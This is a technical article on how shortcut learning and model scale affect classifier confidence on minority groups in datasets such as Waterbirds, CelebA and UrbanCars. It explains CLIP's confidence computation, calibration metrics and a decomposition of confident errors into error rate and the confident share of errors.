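# Does Large-Scale Pretraining Make Image Models Less Confident When Shortcuts Mislead Them, or Only Wrong Less Often?

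## Shortcuts, minority groups and confidence in pretrained image models

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list and gives that choice a probability, called its confidence. Many classifiers reach the right class by a shortcut. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as those of real use. Relying on the background is a common shortcut. Photographs of gulls mostly show water and photographs of woodpeckers mostly show trees, so a classifier can sort most birds into waterbirds and landbirds by background while learning little about the birds themselves.

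A classifier that relies on the background labels a picture of a gull in a forest "landbird", perhaps with 95% confidence. If the people who run the system check only predictions below 90%, nobody looks at this one. If the classifier had made the same mistake with 60% confidence, someone would have opened the picture and seen the gull.

Greater scale could lead large pretrained models such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images, to make this mistake less often or with less confidence. Scale here means the number of model parameters or the number of pretraining images, which need not have the same effect. In an invented example, a small model gets 40 out of 100 waterbirds on land wrong, 30 of them at 90% confidence or more. One larger model gets only 20 wrong, 15 of them at that confidence, so three in four of its mistakes still do not reach the reviewer, the same share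 as before. Another larger model still gets 40 wrong, but only 5 are above the threshold, so the reviewer sees the other 35. A table of accuracies would show only the first larger model's improvement.

### Three datasets with known shortcuts

To study this, researchers need images for which they know both the true class and the misleading feature. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the most widely used set, Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs from an existing collection that includes an outline of each bird, and labelled seabirds and waterfowl "waterbird" and all other birds "landbird". They then pasted each bird onto either a water scene (ocean or lake) or a land scene (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class have the matching background.

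In Waterbirds, the background is the spurious attribute, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but does not define it. Images that share a label and an attribute value form a group, so Waterbirds has four groups. The minority groups are waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, which are rare in the training data because they do not match the usual pairing of bird and background. Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any group. The counts below, for Waterbirds and a second dataset, CelebA, come from *Mind the GAP* (2024).

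| Dataset | Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Non-blond man | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
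| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |

A rule that used only the background would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images (95%) and wrong on every image in the two minority groups. It would be right on exactly half of the test set, where Sagawa and colleagues gave each kind of bird equal numbers of land and water backgrounds to have enough rare images to measure. Their reported average accuracy, however, weights each group by its share of the training set, which is 1.2% for waterbirds on land. A model could misclassify every waterbird on land and lose little more than one point of average accuracy.

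Waterbirds also has some wrong labels. This complicates studies of confidence because when a model correctly identifies a mislabelled bird with high confidence, the benchmark counts it as a confident error. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) includes tests on a version with corrected labels.

CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities that were not composed to test shortcuts. Sagawa and colleagues use it for a task in which models tell blond hair from other hair, with gender as the spurious attribute. About 24% of the women in the training set are blond and about 2% of the men, so being male is strong evidence against "blond", while being female leaves hair color uncertain. Of the 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men. The test set has only 180 such images, which limits what anyone can learn about confidence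 from CelebA, especially for accurate models. A model that is right on half of the blond men leaves 90 errors whose confidence one can examine, while a model that is right on 90% leaves 18.

The classes in both datasets are also unequal in size. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, treat this class imbalance as a separate problem from the spurious attribute, because the imbalance biases models toward the larger class whatever the background. In their training set, 23% of the birds are waterbirds. When a trained model classifies a waterbird on land as a landbird, the cause may be the forest background, the larger number of landbirds in the training set, or both.

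UrbanCars removes that ambiguity but adds a complication. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built each image from a car in the centre, a background scene, and a smaller object to the right of the car. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from "country" cars, such as trucks and vans. Each class has 4,000 training images. The background and the smaller object are both spurious attributes. Urban cars usually appear in places such as alleys, next to objects such as fire hydrants or stop signs, while country cars usually appear in places such as forest roads, next to cows or horses. Each attribute matches the car's class 95% of the time, independently of the other.

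Two labels, two backgrounds and two kinds of object make eight groups. Within each class, both attributes match the label in 90.25% of training images (0.95 × 0.95), only the background is wrong in 4.75%, only the object is wrong in another 4.75%, and both are wrong in 0.25%, or about ten images per class. Li and colleagues balanced the validation and test sets across the groups. For copyright reasons, they released the code that composes the images but not the images themselves. The test set has 500 images in the original work and 1,000 in *Inference Dynamics* (2026), which is about 62 or 125 per group, fewer than the number of blond men in CelebA.

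### How CLIP produces a class and a confidence

Most of the work on this question uses CLIP, which computes its confidence in an unusual way. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained two networks together, one for images and one for text (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). Each network turns its input into a vector (an embedding) in a shared space, and CLIP scales every vector to length one. The similarity of an image and a text is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, a number between −1 and 1.

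Training goes in batches of N image-text pairs; Radford and colleagues used N = 32,768. For every batch CLIP computes all N × N similarities. Only the N on the diagonal belong to true pairs. Write s(i, j) for the similarity of image i and text j, and α for the logit scale, a multiplier that the model learns along with everything else. The loss for image i is

−log [ exp(α·s(i, i)) / Σⱼ exp(α·s(i, j)) ]

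where the sum runs over all N texts in the batch. The loss is small when the image lies much closer to its own text than to the others. The same formula with the roles swapped gives a loss for each text against all the images, and training minimises the average of the two.

*Generative Models* (2026) notes that the only supervision is which text belongs to which image. Nothing marks which part of the image the caption describes. If captions about gulls tend to come with pictures of the sea, the sea helps match image to caption, and this objective rewards using it just as it rewards using the bird's shape.

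Zero-shot classification applies the two trained networks to a new task without further training. The user writes one short prompt per class, such as "a photo of a waterbird", and CLIP embeds each prompt. It assigns an image to the class whose prompt embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding. To compute probabilities, CLIP multiplies each cosine similarity by α to get the logits, then applies the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials. The confidence is the largest probability.

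The scale does a great deal of work here. It started at about 14 in training, and Radford and colleagues capped it at 100 to keep training stable. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction*, use a temperature of 0.01, which is the same thing as a scale of 100. With two classes the formula simplifies to

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−α·d))

where d is the difference between the two cosines. Suppose the gull in the forest has a cosine of 0.25 with the landbird prompt and 0.22 with the waterbird prompt. The difference of 0.03 becomes a logit difference of 3, and the confidence in "landbird" is 95%. A difference of 0.01 would have given 73%, and one of 0.05 more than 99%. With no scaling at all, the same 0.03 would give 51%. So the step from "hardly sure" to "nearly certain" can come from a few hundredths of cosine similarity.

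The 95% also depends on the number of prompts. With nine prompts trailing the winner by 0.03 instead of one, the confidence would be 69%. CLIP learned its softmax scale during pretraining, when the softmax ran over 32,768 texts at a time. The pretraining objective doesn't require the probability in a two-way choice between bird prompts to match the share of birds that CLIP gets right, so whether they match has to be measured.

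The wording of the prompts also affects confidence, since a different prompt has a different embedding and so different cosines. The wording can also introduce the shortcut. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) leave "urban" and "country" out of their UrbanCars prompts because those words also describe the backgrounds. They instead use compact, sports and sedan for one class, and truck, jeep and pickup for the other. The obvious prompt for Waterbirds has the same problem, because "waterbird" contains "water". When each class has several prompts, the closest prompt is enough to find the predicted class, but calculating a confidence also requires a rule for merging the prompts of a class, for example by averaging their embeddings or adding up their probabilities. Different rules can give different confidences for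 the same image. A reported confidence for zero-shot CLIP is therefore hard to interpret without the prompts, the merging rule and the scale.

### Training on the task, and judging the confidence

Zero-shot CLIP is not trained on the Waterbirds training set, which has 56 images of waterbirds on land. Any link it makes between waterbirds and water comes from web images and their captions. "Minority group" still means a group that is rare in the Waterbirds training set.

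Training the model on the task changes that. A linear probe keeps the pretrained network frozen and trains only a linear classifier on its features, while fine-tuning continues training the network's own weights. Radford and colleagues point out that the zero-shot classifier is also linear, with weights that the text network generates from the prompts. But a probe learns its weights from the labelled images, including the shortcut, and the size of those weights, rather than a scale kept from pretraining, determines how large its logits and confidence become.

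For any of these models one can ask whether the confidence is worth believing. A model is calibrated if its confidence agrees with its accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right. The usual summary of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the n predictions into M bins of similar confidence, B₁ to B_M, and computes

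ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

where |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m, acc(Bₘ) the share of them that are right and conf(Bₘ) their average confidence. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions at 95% confidence, of which 90 are right, and 100 at 70%, of which 70 are right. The gaps are 0.05 and 0, each with a weight of one half, and the ECE is 0.025. On a two-class task the winning class always has a probability of at least 50%, so only the upper half of the usual equal-width bins ever fills.

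The most common fix is temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's logits by one number, T. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) describes T as a constant tuned after training. According to *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), T is usually chosen to maximize the likelihood of the labels in held-out data. A T above 1 lowers the model's confidence in every prediction, and a T below 1 raises it. The class with the largest logit stays the same, so accuracy does not change. With T = 2, the gull's logit difference drops from 3 to 1.5 and the confidence in "landbird" from 95% to 82%. For zero-shot CLIP, this is equivalent to reducing the logit scale from 100 to 50. Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out data and the test data come from the same distribution. That assumption needs checking for Waterbirds, because a T fitted on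 images with the training set's mix of groups may not suit the test set, where backgrounds are balanced.

Confidence matters because people act on it. In selective classification, a system accepts a model's prediction only if the model's confidence reaches a threshold. Otherwise it abstains or passes the case to a person, as in Guo and colleagues' example of a diagnostic network that passes uncertain cases to a doctor. Coverage is the share of images for which the system accepts the prediction. Dong and colleagues apply this rule to CLIP and summarize the results with a risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate among accepted predictions against coverage as the threshold changes. A higher threshold sends more images to people and, if errors tend to have low confidence, leaves fewer errors among the accepted predictions. The system would accept the gull prediction at 95% confidence under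 any threshold up to 95%. To reject it, the operator would have to set a higher threshold, which would also send every other prediction at or below 95% to a person, including the correct ones.

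## Measuring the number of errors and the confidence of each one separately

A confidence threshold divides a group's predictions into those that the system keeps and those that it sends to a person. Three proportions describe what happens to a group at threshold t:

- e, the error rate, is the share of the group's images that the model gets wrong.
- h, the confident share of errors, is the share of those wrong predictions with a confidence of at least t.
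- k is the share of the group's correct predictions with a confidence of at least t.

The confident-error rate is the share of all images in the group that the model gets wrong with a confidence of at least t. It follows that

confident-error rate = e × h

For any model, group and confidence threshold, the probability that a prediction is both wrong and confident equals the probability that it is wrong times the probability that it is confident when wrong.

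Other papers already use this product under different names. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, call it the generalized risk, and point out that a system can avoid undetected failures either by making fewer errors or by detecting the ones it makes. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports that Meta AI answered 31.7% of legal test cases wrongly while rating its confidence at 9 out of 10 or higher, compared with 6.7% for ChatGPT. Those two figures alone don't show whether Meta AI made more errors or gave them higher confidence ratings.

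Greater scale reduces only the number of errors if the error rate, e, falls while the share of errors made with high confidence, h, stays the same. It lowers the confidence of the errors if h falls. The confident-error rate is e × h, so if e halves and h falls by a fifth, that rate drops to 40% of its old value (0.5 × 0.8).

### Three models compared

Suppose a small model, A, and two larger models, B and C, classify the same minority group at a threshold of 90%. Each keeps 90% of its correct predictions.

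| Per 100 images | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors (e) | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Confident share of errors (h) | 70% | 70% | 35% |
| Confident errors (e × h) | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| Correct predictions kept | 54 | 72 | 54 |
| Accuracy on the predictions kept | 66% | 84% | 79% |
| Images sent to a person | 18 | 14 | 32 |
| Errors among those images | 12 | 6 | 26 |

B and C both halve A's confident-error rate. If a person reviews every doubtful case and always gets it right, both systems end up with 14 wrong answers, but C needs 32 reviews and B needs 14. Without a reviewer, C gives 40 wrong answers and B gives 20. A reviewer who makes mistakes would also leave C with more wrong answers than B, because C has more than twice as many cases to review.

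If a confident error costs ten times as much as a review, 100 images cost 298 units with A, 154 with B and 172 with C. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* includes a similar calculation for pairs of ImageNet classifiers. In one pair, the more accurate model had the lower cost whenever the system abstained on up to 70% of images. But that model was 8 percentage points more accurate, and its ECE was less than one point higher, so the result is weak evidence about a model like C, whose h is half of A's.

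### When abstaining raises a group's accuracy

Without a threshold, the group's accuracy is 1 − e. With one, the system keeps (1 − e)k correct predictions and eh wrong ones per image, so its accuracy on what it keeps is

(1 − e)k / [(1 − e)k + eh]

This exceeds 1 − e exactly when k > (1 − e)k + eh. Subtracting (1 − e)k from both sides gives ek > eh, so k > h. Abstaining therefore raises a group's accuracy exactly when the threshold keeps a larger share of the correct predictions than of the errors. This condition doesn't depend on the error rate, as long as the group has both errors and correct predictions, so a threshold can raise accuracy in a group with many errors and lower it in one with few.

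Abstaining multiplies the odds that a prediction is correct by k/h, which is 1.29 for both A and B and 2.57 for C. B's kept predictions are more accurate than C's only because B made half as many errors before abstaining.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, derive the same accuracy from the margin, their term for a model's confidence on a scale where a coin toss is zero, made negative if the prediction is wrong. They prove that if a group's margins form a symmetric bell curve, a higher threshold raises the group's accuracy when it starts above one half and lowers it when it starts below. In CelebA's worst group, they found that accuracy fell as the threshold rose, which means that h exceeded k there.

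The bell curve also shows that e and h are linked. If a larger model shifts a curve with A's values (e = 40% and h = 70%) toward correct answers until e is 20%, h falls to about 60% even though the curve's shape hasn't changed. Some fall in h may therefore accompany higher accuracy.

Correcting errors can also raise h, the share of errors that are confident. Suppose a larger model corrects all 12 of A's doubtful errors and 8 of its 28 confident ones. The 20 remaining errors are all confident, so h rises from 70% to 100%, although no error has gained confidence. To find out whether individual errors became less confident, a tester can compare the two models' confidence on each image that both get wrong.

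A lower h also helps little if k falls with it. Suppose model D has A's 40% error rate, h = 35% and k = 45%. Its confident-error rate is 14%, like C's, but its k/h is the same as A's, and so is its accuracy on the predictions kept, 66%. The only difference from A is that D keeps fewer predictions, 41 out of 100 instead of 82. Raising A's temperature could have this effect without retraining, so a study that reports a lower h has to report k too.

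### What the common metrics show about e and h

Worst-group accuracy is 1 − e for the worst group and does not measure h. For example, A and C both score 60%. Yang and colleagues describe worst-group accuracy as the gold standard in this field, but their benchmark also includes other metrics, such as calibration error. The worst group can also differ between models, so comparing models across scale requires the accuracy of each named group.

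Average ECE mixes all groups, so a group with few images barely affects it. ECE within one group is more useful because good calibration there limits confident errors. If a model is perfectly calibrated on a group, at most 10% of its predictions at 90% confidence or more can be wrong. Model A is at least 90% confident on 82 of 100 images, so perfect calibration would allow about 8 confident errors, but it makes 28. However, a low ECE doesn't mean h is low. If a model gives every image 90% confidence and is right on 90% of them, its ECE is zero, but all its errors pass a 90% threshold.

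Mean confidence on errors is more like h and needs no threshold, but it leaves out e, and very different sets of errors can have the same mean. If every error has 80% confidence, h is 0% at a 90% threshold. If half the errors have 60% confidence and half have 100%, the mean is still 80%, but h is 50%.

The Brier score combines the number of errors and their confidence. For two classes, it is the average squared difference between the probability of one class and the outcome, coded as 1 if the image belongs to that class and 0 if not. An error at 95% confidence adds 0.90 to the sum, an error at 60% adds 0.36, and a correct prediction at 95% adds almost nothing. If every prediction above the threshold has 95% confidence and every other prediction has 60%, the scores are 0.31 for A, 0.16 for B and 0.23 for C. An improvement on A's score could therefore come from fewer errors or from less confidence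 in them. Across the ImageNet models in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, the Brier score correlates strongly with the error rate, so the study also reports the part of the score that a regression on the error rate doesn't explain.

The AUROC for telling errors from correct predictions is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen error, with ties counting half. It is the area under the curve that plots k against h as the threshold moves, so 0.5 means that confidence does not help find errors. It does not depend on e or, with two classes, on temperature, which changes confidences but not their order. A model can have a low ECE and still have a poor AUROC. In *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026), a model with 2 billion parameters identified dishes in photographs and stated its confidence in words. Its ECE was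 only 0.011, but its AUROC was 0.56, little better than chance.

Testers need to compute AUROC within each group, because combining groups can change it. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of images from a majority group and a minority group. A model gives 99% confidence to every majority image and gets 5% wrong, and gives 80% confidence to every minority image and gets 40% wrong. The AUROC is 0.5 within each group but 0.75 over both together. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) tests the effect of combining groups on an ImageNet classifier, using 15 types of image corruption as the groups. In 14 of 18 comparisons between two confidence scores, one score had a higher AUROC in every group. In one of those 14, a certain mix of the groups gave the other score the higher overall AUROC on fresh images, by at least 0.05.

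Traub and colleagues propose a summary that averages the generalized risk over all coverages. In the notation used here, it equals (1 − AUROC) × e(1 − e) + e²/2. Fewer errors and better error detection both lower this score, which makes it suitable for ranking systems. But it does not separate the two effects. A model with 20% errors and uninformative confidence (AUROC 0.5) scores 0.10, and so does a model with 40% errors and an AUROC of 0.92.

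### How many errors it takes to measure h

The sample for h is the group's errors, which are far fewer than its images. A model with a 20% error rate on CelebA's 180 test images of blond men leaves 36 errors. Suppose 25 of these are above the threshold, so the measured h is 69%. The Wilson interval, which *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) writes out for proportions of this kind, is

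[h + z²/2n ± z√(h(1 − h)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where n is the number of errors and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. It runs from 53% to 82%. The table gives the same calculation for other minority groups, with a 20% error rate and about 70% of the errors above the threshold.

| Group | Test images | Errors | Confident errors | 95% interval for h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UrbanCars, one of eight groups | 62 | 12 | 8 | 39–86% |
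| CelebA, blond men | 180 | 36 | 25 | 53–82% |
| Waterbirds, waterbirds on land | 642 | 128 | 90 | 62–78% |
| Waterbirds, landbirds on water | 2,255 | 451 | 316 | 66–74% |

The more familiar normal approximation does worse on small samples. In simulations with 100 cases, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found that the approximation's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals. If all 36 errors were high-confidence errors, the normal approximation would give an interval of zero width at 100%, while the Wilson interval would run from 90% to 100%.

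Comparing two models is harder still. With 36 errors each and h around 60% or 70%, the difference in h has a margin of error of roughly 22 points either way, if the two sets of errors are treated as independent. A comparison on CelebA could detect a halving of h, but probably not a fall from 70% to 55%. At a 10% error rate, with 13 of the 18 errors confident, the interval for a single model's h runs from 49% to 88%. Running five trained copies of a model on the same 180 photographs doesn't help much, because the 900 results are not independent.

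Ferdous's data include a comparison of this kind, though on food photographs and without a spurious attribute. Two versions of one vision-language model, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, classified the same 100 heavily darkened images. Each version's confidence threshold was set so that it answered 90% of the undarkened images. The smaller model made 41 errors, 6 of them above its threshold. The larger made 20, none above its threshold. The error rate, e, therefore fell from 41% to 20%, and the share of errors above the threshold, h, apparently fell from 15% to zero. But the confidence interval for 0 out of 20 reaches up to 16%, so h may not have changed.

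Wrong labels also distort h, and they distort it more for accurate models. Suppose wrong labels make every good model appear to have 4 extra confident errors among the 180 blond men. If half of the genuine errors are confident, a model with 36 recorded errors has a measured h of 56% and one with 18 has 61%, a difference due entirely to the labels. This is a realistic worry for CelebA. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) examines 3,839 of its images, and a separate vision-language model disputed the hair-color label of 1,679 of them. Some of the disputed images are plainly mislabelled, and others show hair that people could call either color. Traub and colleagues also found ambiguous or wrong labels behind the most confident failures of two methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. A tester should look at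 the confident errors one by one, which takes little time when there are 25.

### Sample size and accuracy both bias ECE

An estimate of h from few errors is noisy and can be too high or too low. ECE can also be biased. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* analyses this problem. Grouping predictions into bins biases ECE downward when gaps in opposite directions cancel within a bin. Having few images per bin biases it upward, because ECE takes the absolute value of each bin's gap, so chance gaps in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling.

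Even a perfectly calibrated model will show a gap between confidence and accuracy by chance, averaging about 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/m) in a bin of m images with accuracy p. If such a model had a confidence close to 80% on every image, its ECE over ten equally full bins would be about 0.075 on the 180 blond men and about 0.010 on the 9,767 non-blond women. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi, 2026) reports this effect of sample size in a model that predicts deaths after heart attacks. On a measure similar to ECE, the model averaged 0.0130 in samples of 500 patients and 0.0044 in samples of 32,000. The paper's best correction reduced the small-sample figure to 0.0067. *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis* (2023) found that differences in calibration between light-skinned and dark-skinned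 patients were artifacts of the different sample sizes.

Drawing equally large samples from each group removes this effect, but the chance gap still depends on accuracy, through p(1 − p). On the same 180 images, a smaller model with 60% accuracy would have an ECE of about 0.092 and a larger one with 80% accuracy about 0.075, even if both were perfectly calibrated. The larger model would seem better calibrated only because it makes fewer errors. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* includes ImageNet models that differ in size and pretraining. After temperature scaling, whether the more accurate ones had lower or higher ECE depended on the number of bins. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) finds that the number of bins with the least bias grows with the sample size, so no single number suits both a small group and a large one. Anyone who reports ECE for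 a group should give the number of images, the number of bins, and the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would get by chance.

### What to report for each group and model size

The tester should choose the threshold before looking at the test set and report it with the temperature and, for zero-shot models, the prompts. The tester should also report how many parameters each model has and how many images it was pretrained on. The example below is invented and uses the 180 blond men with a threshold of 90%.

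| Number to report | Calculation | Example (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, e | errors / images | 36/180 = 20% (15–26%) |
| Confident share of errors, h | confident errors / errors | 25/36 = 69% (53–82%) |
| Confident-error rate, e × h | confident errors / images | 25/180 = 14% (10–20%) |
| Share of correct predictions kept, k | correct predictions kept / correct predictions | 130/144 = 90% (84–94%) |
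| Coverage | predictions kept / images | 155/180 = 86% (80–90%) |
| Accuracy on the predictions kept | correct predictions kept / predictions kept | 130/155 = 84% (77–89%) |
| Mean confidence on errors | average over the errors; interval by resampling images | 88% |
| AUROC within the group | correct predictions against errors; interval by resampling images | 0.65 |

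## How a model can be calibrated on average and confidently wrong on a minority group

A model that is well calibrated on average can still make almost any number of errors in a small group, with almost any level of confidence. We can show this from the image counts of the Waterbirds training set, without training a network.

### A classifier that sees only the background

Imagine a classifier that can tell land from water but cannot see the bird. It has only two probabilities to learn, one for each background. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the true class. If a share q of the land images show landbirds, and the classifier gives "landbird" a probability of p on land, its average loss there is

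−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

This is smallest when p = q, so training pushes the classifier's predicted probabilities toward the frequencies in the training set. Of the 3,554 training images with a land background, 3,498 show landbirds, so on land the classifier predicts "landbird" with 98.4% confidence. Of the 1,241 with a water background, 1,057 show waterbirds, so on water it predicts "waterbird" with 85.2% confidence.

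| | Land background | Water background | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Landbird | Waterbird | |
| Confidence | 98.4% | 85.2% | 95.0% in training, 91.8% in the test set |
| Accuracy on the training mix | 98.4% | 85.2% | 95.0% |
| Accuracy on the balanced test set | 77.8% | 22.2% | 50.0% |
| Calibration error on the test set | 20.6 points | 63.0 points | 41.8 points |

On the training mix, confidence equals accuracy for both backgrounds, so the ECE is zero. Yet the classifier misclassifies every waterbird on land with 98.4% confidence and every landbird on water with 85.2% confidence. At a 90% threshold, h, the share of errors that are confident, is 100% for waterbirds on land and zero for landbirds on water. Lowering the threshold to 85% raises h to 100% for landbirds on water as well.

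The same classifier has an ECE of about 42 points on the balanced test set, where only the mix of images is different. An operator might never see that figure. As Sagawa and colleagues point out, a validation set is typically a random part of the available training data, and on such a set this classifier's ECE would be close to zero. Sagawa and colleagues balanced their validation set on purpose. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) add in *Out of Spuriousity* that anyone who tunes a method on the balanced Waterbirds validation set gets information about the test distribution.

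A finer version of ECE would not reveal the overconfidence on the minority group either. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021) shows that ordinary ECE can hide large errors because it pools predictions of different classes. In the paper's example, a model assigns half the images to one class and half to another, always with 60% confidence. It is right on 20% of the first half and all of the second, so its accuracy is 60% and its ECE is zero. The paper proposes top-label calibration, which requires confidence to match accuracy separately for each predicted class. The background-only classifier also meets this requirement, because each of its two confidence levels belongs to a single predicted class.

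Some trained networks come close to this imaginary classifier. The clearest cases come from shortcut experiments with simple features. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports models with about 50% accuracy averaged over the groups and almost 0% in the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. After one pass through the data, its average accuracy, weighted by the training mix, was 93.8%, but its worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. After 300 passes, those figures were 97.3% and 60.0%, so the network had learned a good deal about the birds as well.

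### Adding evidence from the bird

Suppose a classifier uses the bird as well as the background and weighs the two optimally. It then follows Bayes' theorem, which is simplest in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of one class against the other. In the form used by *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025), the log-odds after seeing evidence equal the log-odds before plus the weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the evidence's probability under one class to its probability under the other.

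Yang and colleagues split a classifier's prediction in a similar way, into one term for the core features (here, the bird), one for the attribute and one for the class frequencies. On a land background, the log-odds of "landbird" without any evidence from the bird itself are log(3,498/56) = 4.13. About 1.2 of this comes from the larger number of landbirds in the training set and about 2.9 from the background. On water, the background contributes about 2.9 toward "waterbird", but the class frequencies reduce this by 1.2, to 1.7. The log-odds against the correct class are therefore higher for a waterbird on land than for a landbird on water. The whole difference comes from the class frequencies, since the background counts about equally against both.

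The following model of the bird's contribution is illustrative and does not describe any particular network. Let w be the weight of evidence for "waterbird" that the classifier gets from the bird alone. We assume w is normally distributed with variance d², and that its mean is d²/2 for waterbirds and −d²/2 for landbirds. The number d (unrelated to the cosine difference in CLIP's formula) is the distance between the two means in standard deviations, so better features give a larger d.

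The variance has to be twice the mean. If w is the correct weight of evidence, the waterbird curve must be e^w times as high as the landbird curve at every w. Dividing a normal waterbird curve with mean μ and variance σ² by e^w therefore has to give the landbird curve. The result is a normal curve with mean μ − σ², multiplied by exp(σ²/2 − μ). The area under the landbird curve must be one, so σ² = 2μ. *Using evidence to make decisions* (2020) quotes the statistician I. J. Good as saying that Alan Turing found this relation in his unpublished war work.

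For a waterbird on land, the log-odds of "landbird" are 4.13 − w. They follow a normal distribution with mean m = 4.13 − d²/2 and standard deviation d, and the classifier is wrong when they are positive. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution and φ for its density, this gives

e = Φ(m/d)

mean log-odds on errors = m + d · φ(m/d) / Φ(m/d)

A confidence of 90% corresponds to log-odds of log 9, or 2.20, so at that threshold

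h = Φ((m − 2.20)/d) / Φ(m/d)

For landbirds on water, the same formulas hold with 1.75 in place of 4.13. The column "accuracy from the bird alone" shows how accurate the same features would be if both kinds of bird were equally common and there were no background to use.

| d | Accuracy from the bird alone | Waterbirds on land: e | Mean log-odds on errors | h at 90% | Landbirds on water: e | h at 90% |
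|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 4.1 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 69% | over 99.9% | 3.6 | 92% | 89% | 19% |
| 2 | 84% | 86% | 2.7 | 57% | 45% | 25% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 2.3 | 44% | 18% | 28% |
| 4 | 98% | 17% | 2.1 | 39% | 6% | 29% |

The effect of better features on how the classifier handles waterbirds on land depends on how good the features already are. Up to d = 2, the classifier still gets most of these birds wrong, but with less and less confidence. After that, better features mainly remove errors and do less to reduce confidence in those that remain. Between d = 2 and d = 4, the error rate falls by four-fifths, while h falls by about a third. The confident-error rate drops from 49% to 6.5%, and most of that drop would have happened even if h had not changed.

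For landbirds on water, better features reduce the number of errors but make the classifier slightly more confident in those that remain. The class frequencies partly offset the background's effect on these birds, so without evidence from the bird, the classifier's confidence is only 85.2% and no error reaches the 90% threshold. With better features, some of the remaining errors come from landbirds that look like waterbirds, and the classifier adds this false evidence to the evidence from the background.

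As d grows, the log-odds of the errors approach the same distribution in both groups, whatever the background's initial pull. The mean of the bell curve moves far below zero, and only its upper tail produces errors. For positive log-odds L, the height of that tail is proportional to exp(mL/d² − L²/2d²). Because m/d² approaches −1/2, this becomes exp(−L/2), an exponential distribution with a mean of 2. Log-odds of 2 correspond to a confidence of 88%. The share of the remaining errors at 90% confidence or more approaches exp(−2.20/2), which is one third.

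A confidence threshold still becomes more useful as d increases, because correct predictions become more confident. Among waterbirds on land, the share of correct predictions that pass the 90% threshold, k, is 11% for d = 2, 49% for d = 3 and 79% for d = 4. At d = 2, k is far below h, so abstaining lowers the group's accuracy from 14% to 3%. At d = 4, abstaining raises it from 83% to 91%.

The model also gives the accuracy behind a stated confidence. Take all waterbirds on land for which the classifier's confidence corresponds to log-odds of c, whichever class it predicts. Comparing the height of the bell curve at −c (right) and at +c (wrong) shows that the log-odds of being right are

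c × (1 − 2b/d²)

where b is the 4.13 from the background and the class frequencies together. For landbirds on land, the minus sign becomes a plus. A stated 90% then has these meanings:

| d | Actual accuracy at 90% confidence, waterbirds on land | Actual accuracy at 90% confidence, landbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 54% | 98.5% |
| 4 | 74% | 96.6% |

On the training mix, exactly 90% of these predictions are correct across the two groups combined. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by so much that accuracy slightly above 90% on landbirds makes up for accuracy far below 90% on waterbirds.

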